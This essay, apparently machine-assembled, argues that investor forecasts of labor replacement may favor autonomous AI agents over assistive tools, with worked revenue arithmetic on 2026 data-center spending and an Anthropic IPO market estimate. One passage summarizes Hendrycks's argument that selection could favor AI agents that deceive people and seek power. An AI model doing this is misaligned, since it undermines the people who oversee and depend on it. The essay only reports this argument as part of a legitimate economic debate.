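# How labor-replacement forecasts in AI investment favor autonomous systems

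## How investors could favor autonomous AI without users asking for it

Developers of artificial intelligence raise much of their money on forecasts of labor replacement, estimates of what companies will pay for software that does the work of employees. These forecasts can affect what developers build as well as their share prices. If investors pay more for a system that finishes work alone than for one that helps a person finish it, developers have a reason to build the first kind, regardless of what users prefer. A simpler explanation for the spread of autonomous systems is that customers want them. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because more autonomous software reaches the market either way.

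A software vendor can use one language model to build two quite different products for an insurer's claims department. One is a drafting aid. A claims handler opens a file, asks the software for a summary and a draft letter, corrects the letter and decides whether to pay. The insurer pays a fixed fee for each handler who uses the aid, which is called seat pricing. The other product is an agent that reads the file, asks the customer for missing documents, decides the claim, sends the payment and closes the file. The vendor sets the agent's price by comparison with a handler's salary.

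The drafting aid provides assistance, which economists also call augmentation. It helps a person who still does the work, directs it and is responsible for it. The agent is an example of labor substitution, in which AI does work that a person was paid to do or would have been paid to do. It is also an example of autonomous task completion, because it takes a claim from request to result without a person approving the steps.

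A vendor can please users, buyers or investors while annoying one of the other groups. Users are the people who work with the system or whom it serves, in this example the handler and the customer waiting for a check. The buyer is the organization that pays for the system, here the insurer. Investors supply equity or debt to the vendor or the insurer.

An investor might care which product the vendor builds because an agent could bring in far more revenue than a drafting aid. Suppose, using made-up round figures, that a country has 300,000 claims handlers, each costing an employer $70,000 a year. The vendor charges $600 a year for a seat of the drafting aid, or $17,500, a quarter of a handler's cost, for an agent that does one handler's work. If the vendor won every customer in the country, it would collect $180 million a year from seats or $5.25 billion a year from agents. Investors call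 this maximum the total addressable market. An investor who was certain that the drafting aid would work, and gave the agent only a 4 percent chance, would still expect slightly more revenue from the agent. This calculation leaves out a great deal. The agent costs more to run, a wrong payment does more damage than a clumsy draft, and rival vendors would push the agent's price down from a quarter of a salary toward the cost of computing. But the agent's potential revenue is 29 times larger, so it could keep its advantage after many such adjustments.

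AI can replace workers without being autonomous. A drafting aid that doubled each handler's output might let the insurer employ half as many handlers, with a person still deciding every claim. An autonomous agent could also replace no one, if it cleared a backlog that nobody would have paid a person to clear. But pricing links autonomy to labor replacement. As long as a handler has to approve each step, the insurer keeps paying the handler, and the vendor will struggle to charge a fee that only makes sense if it replaces the handler's salary.

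### Selection without intent

Investors could favor autonomous AI without anyone wanting autonomy for its own sake. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) explained how a market can arrive at a pattern that no participant aims at. He objected to the textbook assumption of his day that firms maximize profit. Under uncertainty, he argued, a firm cannot know which action will bring the most profit, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. In his account, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether their results come from reasoning or luck. A firm can survive without earning the largest possible profit, as long as it does better than its actual competitors, however poorly they perform.

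He illustrates this with a thought experiment. Thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict that before long everyone still moving will be on it. If someone then moves the stations to a different road, the pattern of travel changes, even though no traveler has changed course.

Unlike the travelers, firms also watch each other and copy whatever the successful ones have in common, often without knowing which feature mattered. Alchian thought that conventional markups and standard accounting ratios began this way. Some firms copy badly and discover something new by accident. In his account, then, firms differ, some last longer than others, and the rest imitate the ones that last. He accepted that businesspeople plan, but argued that the prediction holds even where they plan poorly.

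He applied this to employment. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with less labor relative to capital. Asking the firms would not have revealed this change. Similarly, an AI founder may be right that no investor ever told her to take the human out of the process, but investors may still have filled the market with companies like hers by turning down the ones that kept the human in.

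The argument could hold even if everyone involved denied it, so it needs some other check. Alchian also warned against reading too much into a firm's survival. Borrowing an example from the mathematician Borel, he imagined two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, with each pair playing until the winner of the first toss was back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years. He concluded that nobody can rule out luck as the reason a firm has lasted without knowing how many firms started. If a company that sells agents becomes a giant, that is weak evidence that autonomy was the cause unless one also knows how many agent companies and drafting-aid companies started, and how much money each had.

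According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the argument, evolutionary economists prize Alchian's 1950 paper for reviving their tradition, while mainstream economists prize it as a defense of the idea that firms maximize. Alchian wrote that how common a type of firm becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. The spread of autonomous systems therefore wouldn't prove that they served customers best, though a reader relying on the mainstream interpretation might conclude that it did, because success can only come from among the things people actually tried.

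### Five links from forecast to behavior

Investors can affect both probabilities. In Alchian's account, a company's survival depends on realized profit, but a young AI company can lose money for years as long as investors keep funding it. Venture capital firms can fund any company they expect to become profitable later, so during those years a forecast of profit takes the place of profit. Founders also notice which kinds of companies get funded, and more of them start similar ones. The term capital-market selection describes this process, in which investors' choices about what to fund, and at what price, help determine which products and developers survive, grow and are imitated.

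For capital-market selection to favor autonomous AI because of labor-replacement forecasts, five things have to happen in order. In the insurance example they would look like this:

1. A developer or an investor forecasts revenue from doing claims handlers' work.
2. Because of the forecast, investors value the agent company more highly than the drafting-aid company.
3. The higher valuation brings the agent company more funding, or funding on easier terms.
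4. Managers turn the money into product targets, such as the share of files that the system closes without a person.
5. Engineers change the system's behavior to meet the targets. It stops asking for approval before it sends a payment, say, or passes fewer difficult files to a handler.

Forecasts, valuations and funding rounds are public because companies advertise them or have to disclose them. Product targets sometimes appear in price lists and remarks to shareholders. The influence of these targets on system behavior is the hardest part to document. A developer may announce that its agent now works for hours without interruption, but it rarely publishes how it made that decision or what training objective followed. The change could also have happened because the underlying model became reliable enough to need less checking, or because users grew tired of clicking "approve". Some writers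 argue that agents outperform tools, and some economists argue that investment favors automation in general, in which case AI forecasts would be only part of the cause. Autonomy could increase after funding under any of these explanations, so the timing alone doesn't show that investors caused it.

### Selection arguments in AI safety

Writers on AI safety have applied selection to AI before, mostly to support broader conclusions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three, because developers make many different systems, adapt new ones from old ones, and imitate products that sell. He argues that businesses that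 give more of their work to AI will beat those that keep people at any stage, as a clothing maker with industrial looms beats one with hand looms. He therefore expects developers to copy most the systems that reach their goals "autonomously with little human intervention". He also describes how people might check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks in the name of efficiency.

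Hendrycks then makes a much stronger claim, that selection will favor AI agents that deceive people and seek power. The argument about investors depends only on his claim about autonomy. It also has investors doing the selecting, whereas in his account the companies and governments that adopt AI do it. He cites the rise in corporate AI investment from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021 when arguing that governments exercise little oversight, but he does not ask what the investors were selecting for.

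In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as each comes to depend less on human labor, even if no AI system seizes power. They describe several economic pressures in this direction, including one on investors. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, so investors have a strong incentive to fund businesses that run on AI. Employers owe minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions for human staff and almost nothing comparable for software. And once people expect AI to take over some kind of task, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill and spend on AI instead, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit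 and colleagues call this last pressure anticipatory disinvestment. It is the closest to the five links, because the expectation has its effect before the capability exists. However, they reason from incentives and do not trace the mechanism through an actual company's funding and products.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The investment argument doesn't require this, because investors can act on a forecast for years before anyone learns whether it was right, and developers build products to suit it in the meantime. A long stall in progress would probably end the process, though, since investors would stop believing the forecasts.

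The main objection to this argument is that firms choose their AI systems deliberately and governments can regulate the choice. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), raises this objection against Hendrycks using an analogy to domestic animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they satisfy Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders chose which dogs would have puppies. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. Competition need not undermine this control. Airlines compete, but flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as a similar example. They grant that AI will be harder to regulate than either industry, since it has many more uses and even its makers do not fully understand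 how it works.

Hendrycks anticipated the point about deliberate choice. He wrote that people nominally in control often have little room to choose, because a developer who picks anything other than the competitive option loses to one who picks it. Removing a bad trait may make a system less competitive, and someone else can still build the version that has it. Companies also find it hard to stop using a system once they depend on it. On regulation, Hendrycks is closer to his critics than the dispute suggests. He too cites aviation as a model, noting that US commercial aviation deaths fell 95 percent over twenty years, and he wants similar rules for AI. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, because although states can restrain companies, companies can also use their wealth to reshape states and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. And if governments respond to job losses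 by distributing the wealth that AI generates, citizens come to depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes.

The analogy between AI development and animal breeding does more to support the claim that investors could favor autonomous AI than to refute it. If people are breeding AI, its traits depend on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, noting that fighting dogs are domesticated too. They then assume that the "predominant selective pressures" in a market come from consumers. That assumption is doubtful, because an investor who backs an autonomous agent over a drafting aid is also choosing deliberately, and with foresight, for a trait he values.

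In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had objected that many parties select AI systems at different stages and that markets can reward speed to market over safety. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that any harm their products do comes from human intentions such as profit-making. This is a fair answer to a worry about blind evolution, but investors could still favor autonomous AI without users asking for it.

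### Telling investor pressure from demand

So the thing to find out, in any particular case, is whose intentions did the selecting. Three questions help.

If a developer raised a large sum on the strength of a payroll forecast when hardly anyone was paying for its agent, existing demand cannot explain the investment, although expected demand might. The timing alone proves little, because venture capitalists fund most companies before they have much revenue. A comparison with companies selling assistive products at the same stage is more informative. If the agent company raised more money, or raised it at a higher valuation, with no more customers, the forecast probably made the difference.

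Surveys can understate how much autonomy users want from a product. Workers may say they want to approve every payment and then approve them all unread, and people who fear for their jobs have a reason to say they want less autonomy. Still, when a product is much more autonomous than its users say they want, and those users know the task well, their wishes are a poor explanation for the design.

Investors can keep a system autonomous by continuing to fund it after users object. A developer that depends on user demand runs short of money and changes course when complaints mount and customers return to the older product. Investors who keep funding the unpopular version are betting, perhaps sensibly, that users will come to accept it or that the decision isn't up to users.

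All three questions are harder to answer once the buyer is considered. When the insurer signs a contract for the agent, the vendor records a sale, which people normally count as demand, but the handlers may have had no say in it. The insurer also has investors of its own. Its managers might buy the agent because it closes claims more cheaply, or because shareholders expect to hear about AI and a smaller payroll, and the managers themselves may not be sure which reason mattered more. Competition among buyers, which Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. both stress, makes these reasons even harder to separate, since an insurer can lose both customers and shareholders to a cheaper rival at the same time.

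A buyer's later behavior is more informative than the purchase. An insurer that renews the contract after a year, having weighed the salaries saved against reopened files and complaints, is applying something close to Alchian's test of realized profit. If an insurer announces that it is replacing its claims department before it has any savings to report, and shortly before it sells shares, that looks more like indirect investor pressure. The clearest evidence of demand would come from a mutual insurer that buys the same agent and keeps it. The agent is then probably worth the money, because a mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders and has no shareholders to impress.

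## Data centers: the revenue that AI capital spending needs

The largest AI investments are in data centers, which house the chips that train and run models. The sums are so large that many people doubt any source of revenue smaller than the world's total wages could repay them. If they are right, data center owners need AI that replaces workers, even if users would prefer something else. Simple arithmetic can test this claim, and the result depends mostly on how much a customer will pay for AI per worker.

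### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In October 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology writer Fitzgerald (2026), puts the total at $720 to $740 billion. The four companies spent $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this has little to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter was outside its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). S&P Global forecasts that technology infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion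 in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Until recently the companies could pay for all this with cash from their existing businesses. Now they also need to borrow, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Meta borrowed $26 billion of the $29 billion it needed for one data center expansion, and Elon Musk's xAI planned to borrow up to $12.5 billion toward a $20 billion purchase of chips.

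The borrowing continued in 2026. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of the cash from its operations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter and bought back no stock. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over twelve months, down from $14.8 billion the year before (Amazon, 2026). By contrast, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the company's 2027 fiscal year, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

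The companies have also committed to spending much more. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Five companies, including Oracle, which Fitzgerald's totals omit, have combined commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Some of these commitments run for decades.

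A company that has borrowed to build data centers, or signed long leases on them, has to find customers for the capacity even if its managers no longer believe the original forecast, whereas a company that built with spare cash can write off the mistake. Debt and long leases therefore give managers a continuing reason to prefer whichever products bring in the most money per chip.

### How much revenue $725 billion needs

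Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year on $725 billion, which is near the low end of the four companies' plans. Suppose also that everything they buy lasts five years and is then worthless. The yearly payment they need is the same as on a five-year loan at 10 percent:

725 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $191 billion

Power, staff and repairs also cost money. If half of revenue remains after these costs (a 50 percent cash margin), the data centers have to bring in about $382 billion a year.

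The number of customers needed to produce this revenue depends on what vendors sell. An assistant priced at $30 per worker per month would need 1.06 billion subscribers, or 159 million at $200 a month. If vendors instead sell agents that do the work of people earning $60,000 a year, and collect $12,000 for each job replaced, they would need to replace 32 million jobs.

Each of these results rests on guesses, so it helps to change the guesses one at a time.

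| Change to the example | Revenue needed per year | Workers at $30 a month | Workers at $200 a month | Jobs at $12,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $382 billion | 1.06 billion | 159 million | 32 million |
| Investors only get their money back | $290 billion | 806 million | 121 million | 24 million |
| Everything lasts three years | $583 billion | 1.62 billion | 243 million | 49 million |
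| Buildings, 35% of the cost, last 20 years | $308 billion | 856 million | 128 million | 26 million |
| Cash margin is 30% | $638 billion | 1.77 billion | 266 million | 53 million |

The investment firm Research Affiliates makes the three-year case in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), which uses rental prices to estimate what a chip earns over its life. The hourly rate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $1 on the spot market in early 2026. Assuming that customers rent a chip 60 percent of the time, the firm calculates that the chip's revenue drops below its full cost in the fourth year. The chip still covers its electricity bill but no longer earns a return. Research Affiliates concedes that spot prices can overshoot. Hood told analysts in October that demand for Microsoft's computing still exceeded supply, and if the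 shortage lasts, older chips may keep earning for longer than the early 2026 prices implied.

Buildings lower the annual revenue needed because they last longer than the chips. Alphabet says about 35 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and the rest to servers and networking equipment. If that split holds for all four companies, and buildings last 20 years and equipment three, the revenue needed is about $440 billion a year, close to the original answer.

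The 50 percent margin is harder to estimate. AWS's operating profit was 39 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, after depreciation, so its margin before depreciation must be higher. But the owner of a data center often rents it to another company, which builds a product on it and has to pay its own engineers and salespeople. Final customers then have to spend more than $382 billion for the owner to receive that much.

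The figures above cover a single year's investment. S&P Global forecasts that the industry will spend nearly $2 trillion across 2026 and 2027. Assuming the same five-year life, return and margin, that spending requires about $1.05 trillion of revenue a year, or $12,000 a year from each of 87 million jobs.

### Whether only labor replacement is large enough

Changing the equipment's life or the margin changes the number of people required by a factor of two at most. Changing the price changes it by a factor of 33, from 1.06 billion to 32 million. The claim that only labor replacement can repay the investment therefore assumes that an employer will pay $1,000 a month for software that does a job, but far less for software that helps someone do one.

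David Stout, who runs the AI company webAI, thinks the largest developers talk about replacing workers for this reason. In *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026), he writes that a pitch like "Our AI model helps people work 20% faster" cannot justify billions in funding, while a promise to wipe out half of entry-level jobs might. He thinks AI is actually displacing older software rather than workers, and that the developers exaggerate because they need the money. He gives no calculation, and he has a stake in the argument because he favors AI that people and organizations control themselves over the "distant systems" of his larger rivals.

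His 20 percent is still a useful figure. A tool that lets a $60,000 employee do 20 percent more work is worth roughly $12,000 a year to the employer. If the vendor collects a fifth of that value, as in the job-replacement example, it earns $2,400 a year, or $200 a month. The 159 million workers in the table and the 32 million jobs are therefore the same forecast in different forms, because in both, AI supplies about $1.9 trillion worth of work a year and vendors collect a fifth of it.

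The investment therefore needs AI to do an enormous amount of valuable work, but AI doesn't have to do it alone. Assistants at $200 a month would bring in enough revenue if enough people used them. Vendors would need almost as many customers as there are jobs on American payrolls, about 160 million, and each customer would have to get 20 percent more done. An agent that replaces a whole job brings in as much revenue as five of these assistants, and its vendor doesn't have to persuade five people to change how they work. This makes replacement easier to forecast, though not necessarily easier to achieve.

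Like the insurer's drafting aid, assistance at this scale could still cost jobs, and the vendor gets paid in either case.

A second argument for the claim is that data centers are designed to replace human labor, as Quartz describes them. Quartz cites Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School, who sees the spending as a shock aimed at reducing headcount rather than augmenting workers. The article's best evidence is that data centers create few jobs. Microsoft's site in Quincy, Washington, had as many as 500 construction workers and now has 50 permanent staff. JPMorgan's analysts called the combination of accelerating capital spending and stalled job growth unlike anything in a US expansion in 60 years. But the number of people who work in a data center doesn't show what its customers use the chips for. The same building can run an agent that handles insurance claims, a tool that helps people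 draft documents, or a system that ranks advertisements.

### Other revenue

The four companies already have large businesses that can use the chips. The table shows the main businesses in the third quarter of 2026. The last column is the year-over-year increase in quarterly revenue, multiplied by four.

| Business | Revenue in the quarter | Growth over a year | Added revenue at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
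| Google Search | $63.4 billion | 12% | $27 billion |
| Meta, nearly all advertising | $64.6 billion | 26% | $53 billion |
| Amazon advertising | $19.6 billion | 11% | $8 billion |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $52 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $62 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $43 billion |

The Google figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the Azure figure from its *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and the Amazon advertising figure from its *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). In one year, the six businesses together added about $245 billion in annual revenue, nearly two-thirds of the $382 billion in the example.

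That comparison overstates the return on the spending in one respect, because many of these businesses would have grown without AI and part of their growth has to pay for equipment bought in earlier years. But it also leaves out some of the revenue the spending supports, because much of the new equipment replaces old chips whose customers are already paying. Research Affiliates estimates that if chips remain worth running for only three years, about two-thirds of 2026 spending goes to replacement.

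Advertising can probably supply only a modest part of this revenue. Better AI can match advertisements to people more accurately, and Meta's growth suggests that advertisers will pay for results. But Google's paid clicks grew 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months of the year (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Investors worry that chatbots are taking over searches that used to show advertisements. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its results (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

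Cloud rental is the largest source of growth, at about $157 billion a year across the three companies, and the one executives emphasize when they defend the spending. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that customers take new AI chips almost as fast as the company installs them. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Microsoft had contracts for $677 billion of future commercial revenue at the end of September, according to its *FY27 Q1* release. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of "superintelligence" on the Amazon or Alphabet earnings calls.

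Cloud revenue doesn't show where the money ultimately comes from, though, because a company that rents chips has to get the rent from someone else. Some of the largest tenants are AI developers, including Anthropic, which has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Research Affiliates argues that AI users pay less than the full cost of the computing they consume, because developers and cloud companies accept losses to win customers. To that extent, cloud revenue comes from other companies' investors. If the tenants raise that money with forecasts of labor replacement, the data center owner relies on those forecasts too, even if Jassy never mentions payrolls.

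New consumer products are far from supplying the missing revenue. Meta says its new AI model, Muse, is very expensive to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the Gemini app has a billion users. That is close to the 1.06 billion in the worked example, but there every user must pay $30 a month.

Higher-priced assistance is the alternative most relevant to autonomy. Microsoft's previous quarterly report listed 30 million paid seats for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, up from 20 million three months before. At $30 a month, those seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3 percent of what the example requires. Despite this growth, no plausible number of seats at that price would pay for the data centers.

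Microsoft's answer is to charge Copilot customers for usage on top of a per-seat fee. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the number of customers paying this way grew more than 75 percent in the quarter. He said that adding usage charges increases Microsoft's total addressable market and its revenue per user (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), and he linked this to agents taking on "higher-value work". Microsoft has also turned Copilot into a "super app" that combines chat and coding with autonomous functions.

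This is the clearest sign in the data center business of a product changing in a way that would raise revenue. A fixed fee brings in the same $30 whether the assistant writes one email or works all night. Under usage pricing, the vendor earns more when the system does more, and an agent that works unsupervised can do far more than one that waits for a person. Herrera notes that investors were anxious about Copilot's slow start, so they plausibly added some pressure. But buyers chose to pay for the extra usage, and Microsoft has a simpler reason to charge for it, which is that long tasks cost more to run. Nadella's remarks don't show that Microsoft removed an approval step to raise revenue.

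Cloud rental, advertising and higher-priced AI assistants might together repay the spending of 2026 without labor replacement, if the cloud tenants have real customers. The case that labor replacement is needed is much stronger for the nearly $2 trillion planned over two years. It is hard to see advertising and office assistants bringing in a trillion dollars a year, and wages are the only budget clearly large enough.

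The companies may also not expect a 10 percent return. Research Affiliates thinks they may be spending to protect their existing businesses. Alphabet, for example, could lose its search business to a rival with better AI, so it might sensibly accept a poor return on its data centers to avoid a worse loss. Research Affiliates compares this to the late 1990s, when each telecom operator laid fiber to avoid falling behind, and the combined capacity made prices collapse. If defense is the main motive, the scale of the spending is weak evidence of how much labor anyone expects AI to replace.

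### Whether job cuts pay for AI

Many of the companies that spend heavily on AI have also been cutting staff. Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, says in *The unexpected 92,000 drop in payrolls is a clue* (Tully, 2026) that "AI’s not replacing jobs, but job cuts are funding AI expenditures." His own firm bought five AI products in six months and, he says, eliminated no jobs, because each product handled only pieces of what an employee does in a day.

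Some executives have said nearly the same thing about their own companies. Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, spoke of "shifting resources" toward the company's biggest bets. But payroll savings can't have paid for much of Amazon's capital spending, which is set to rise by about $92 billion in 2026. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year.

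Conger's explanation works better for reported profit than for cash. When a company buys a chip, accountants spread the cost over the chip's expected life. Saving $6 billion a year would offset the yearly charge on $30 billion of equipment with a five-year life. An executive who wants to maintain profits as those charges grow has a reason to cut staff, even if AI can't yet do their work and the money for the chips comes from bondholders. The explanation is also more plausible for companies that only buy AI, since their AI bills are much smaller relative to their payrolls.

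At Block, the payments company, the two explanations are hard to separate from outside, and both could be partly right. When Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more. Conger says Block had hired too many people, more than doubling its workforce since 2019, and used AI as an excuse.

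Broader evidence from early 2026 supported Conger. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Just under 70 percent said their firms used AI, and over 90 percent said it had had no effect on employment. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI led firms to lay off 5,000 to 10,000 workers a month in 2025. At the top of that range, replacing 32 million jobs would take more than 260 years. AI has improved a great deal since, so this rate is a poor guide to future job losses, but it does mean that the job cuts of 2025 were weak evidence for the forecasts. An investor who took them as proof that agents could replace staff would have paid too much for agents.

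## Anthropic's stock listing and its $40 trillion market estimate

Data center owners count on rent from tenants such as Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In November 2026 the company held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Beforehand, it gave investors an estimate of its total addressable market based on the work people do rather than on what companies spend on software. The case covers the first three links from forecast to behavior: a forecast, a valuation and a large sum of money. Anthropic also had to publish its accounts, so outsiders can compare the forecast with actual sales.

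On August 25, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors its potential revenue was above $30 trillion a year. People familiar with the plans told the Journal that the company had considered all the work AI models could complete (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). By mid-September, Anthropic had still not publicly explained its method (陆, 2026, *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事*). On October 26, it published its registration statement, or S-1, which companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Press accounts such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) now put the market at $40 trillion. A week after publishing the S-1, Anthropic added its third-quarter accounts, according to the research firm Sacra.

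On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 percent that day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

In August, Anthropic was reportedly seeking to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. By November, its market estimate had grown by a third, but investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, a quarter below the reported target. Investors had learned in the meantime that Anthropic's growth was slowing. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third. Many factors affect the price of a share sale, but recent revenue probably mattered more here than the size of the market.

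### Counting work instead of software

Sellers of business software usually estimate their market from software budgets, because their products make workers more productive but rarely replace them. But Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, says in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) that if Claude can write a program from start to finish, one could argue that its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

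In the insurance example, the market was $180 million a year for the drafting aid and $5.25 billion for the agent. If the vendor counts the work as its market, the figure is everything employers spend on claims handlers, which is $21 billion, or 117 times the market for the drafting aid. The $40 trillion estimate equals $40,000 a year for each of a billion people. A $30-a-month assistant for the same billion people would bring in $360 billion a year.

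The $40 trillion may include more than wages. According to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026), Anthropic tied the figure to the economic value of the work that knowledge workers produce. An accountant's work is normally worth more to her employer than her salary, so a market measured this way can be larger than the payroll. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If workers receive half of it, knowledge workers would have to earn two-thirds of all the pay in the world for their wages alone to reach $40 trillion. That share seems too high, even though they are better paid than most people.

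陆 describes the earlier $30 trillion as the value of work in which AI may take part. That definition covers assistance as well as labor substitution, so it would include a letter that Claude drafts and a claims handler corrects. Brunicki's argument covers only work that the AI does from end to end. An investor who takes the $40 trillion as potential revenue needs something close to Brunicki's version, because an employer who uses Claude to draft letters is still paying the handler who corrects them.

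Even when an agent does the whole job, AI companies collect only part of its value. 陆 gives the example of a company that used to pay people $100 for work that now costs $60. Of the $40 saved, the company might keep $20, and the cloud provider and the firm that built the agent might get $5 each. Some of the remaining $10 would go back to customers because of competition. If Anthropic somehow kept all of that $10 on every piece of knowledge work in the world, it would earn $4 trillion a year, a tenth of the estimate.

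The estimate also has the weakness of valuing work at its current cost. Armstrong reports that, according to Anthropic, each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 percent. After four cuts of 35 percent, a task would cost 18 percent of what it did originally, and customers would have to buy more than five times as many tasks to spend the same amount. So far they have bought many more. After Anthropic cut the price of one model in November 2025, its quarterly growth went from 48 percent to 132 percent. Programmers may have had a long list of software they wanted and could not afford to write, but it is less clear that companies want five times as much accounting.

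### Earlier estimates of this kind

Other companies have claimed enormous markets when preparing to list. In 2019 Uber claimed $6 trillion by valuing every mile people travel in personal cars and on public transport worldwide. WeWork, which rents out office space, claimed $3 trillion for a listing it then abandoned. In May 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes xAI, claimed $28.5 trillion. According to 凤凰网's *超级画饼！Anthropic预计潜在收入超过30万亿美元* (2026), $26.5 trillion of that was for AI, which leaves $2 trillion for rockets, satellites and everything else.

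Uber's method is the closest to Anthropic's. Both companies counted an entire activity, including the parts for which nobody had shown interest in buying a substitute. Anthropic's estimate is more solid in one respect, because employers already pay for knowledge work, whereas most of the driving in Uber's estimate was unpaid driving that people did for themselves.

SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It first raised $75 billion, less than Anthropic's $81 billion, but the total reached about $86 billion after its banks used their option to buy extra shares. Its shares fell from $135 to below $105 in early August before recovering most of the loss. Investors who bought in June had seen the $28.5 trillion figure, but they and later buyers still changed their minds within two months.

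### Skeptics, and the investors who ignore the number

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuation, said before SpaceX listed that estimates of the AI market were reaching and passing the limits of what is plausible. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's $30 trillion "nonsense" and pointed out that the yearly output of the United States is $32.5 trillion. That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic plans to sell worldwide. Dina makes a better comparison, with the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Their combined revenue last year was $2.4 trillion, which makes the $40 trillion market nearly 17 times as large.

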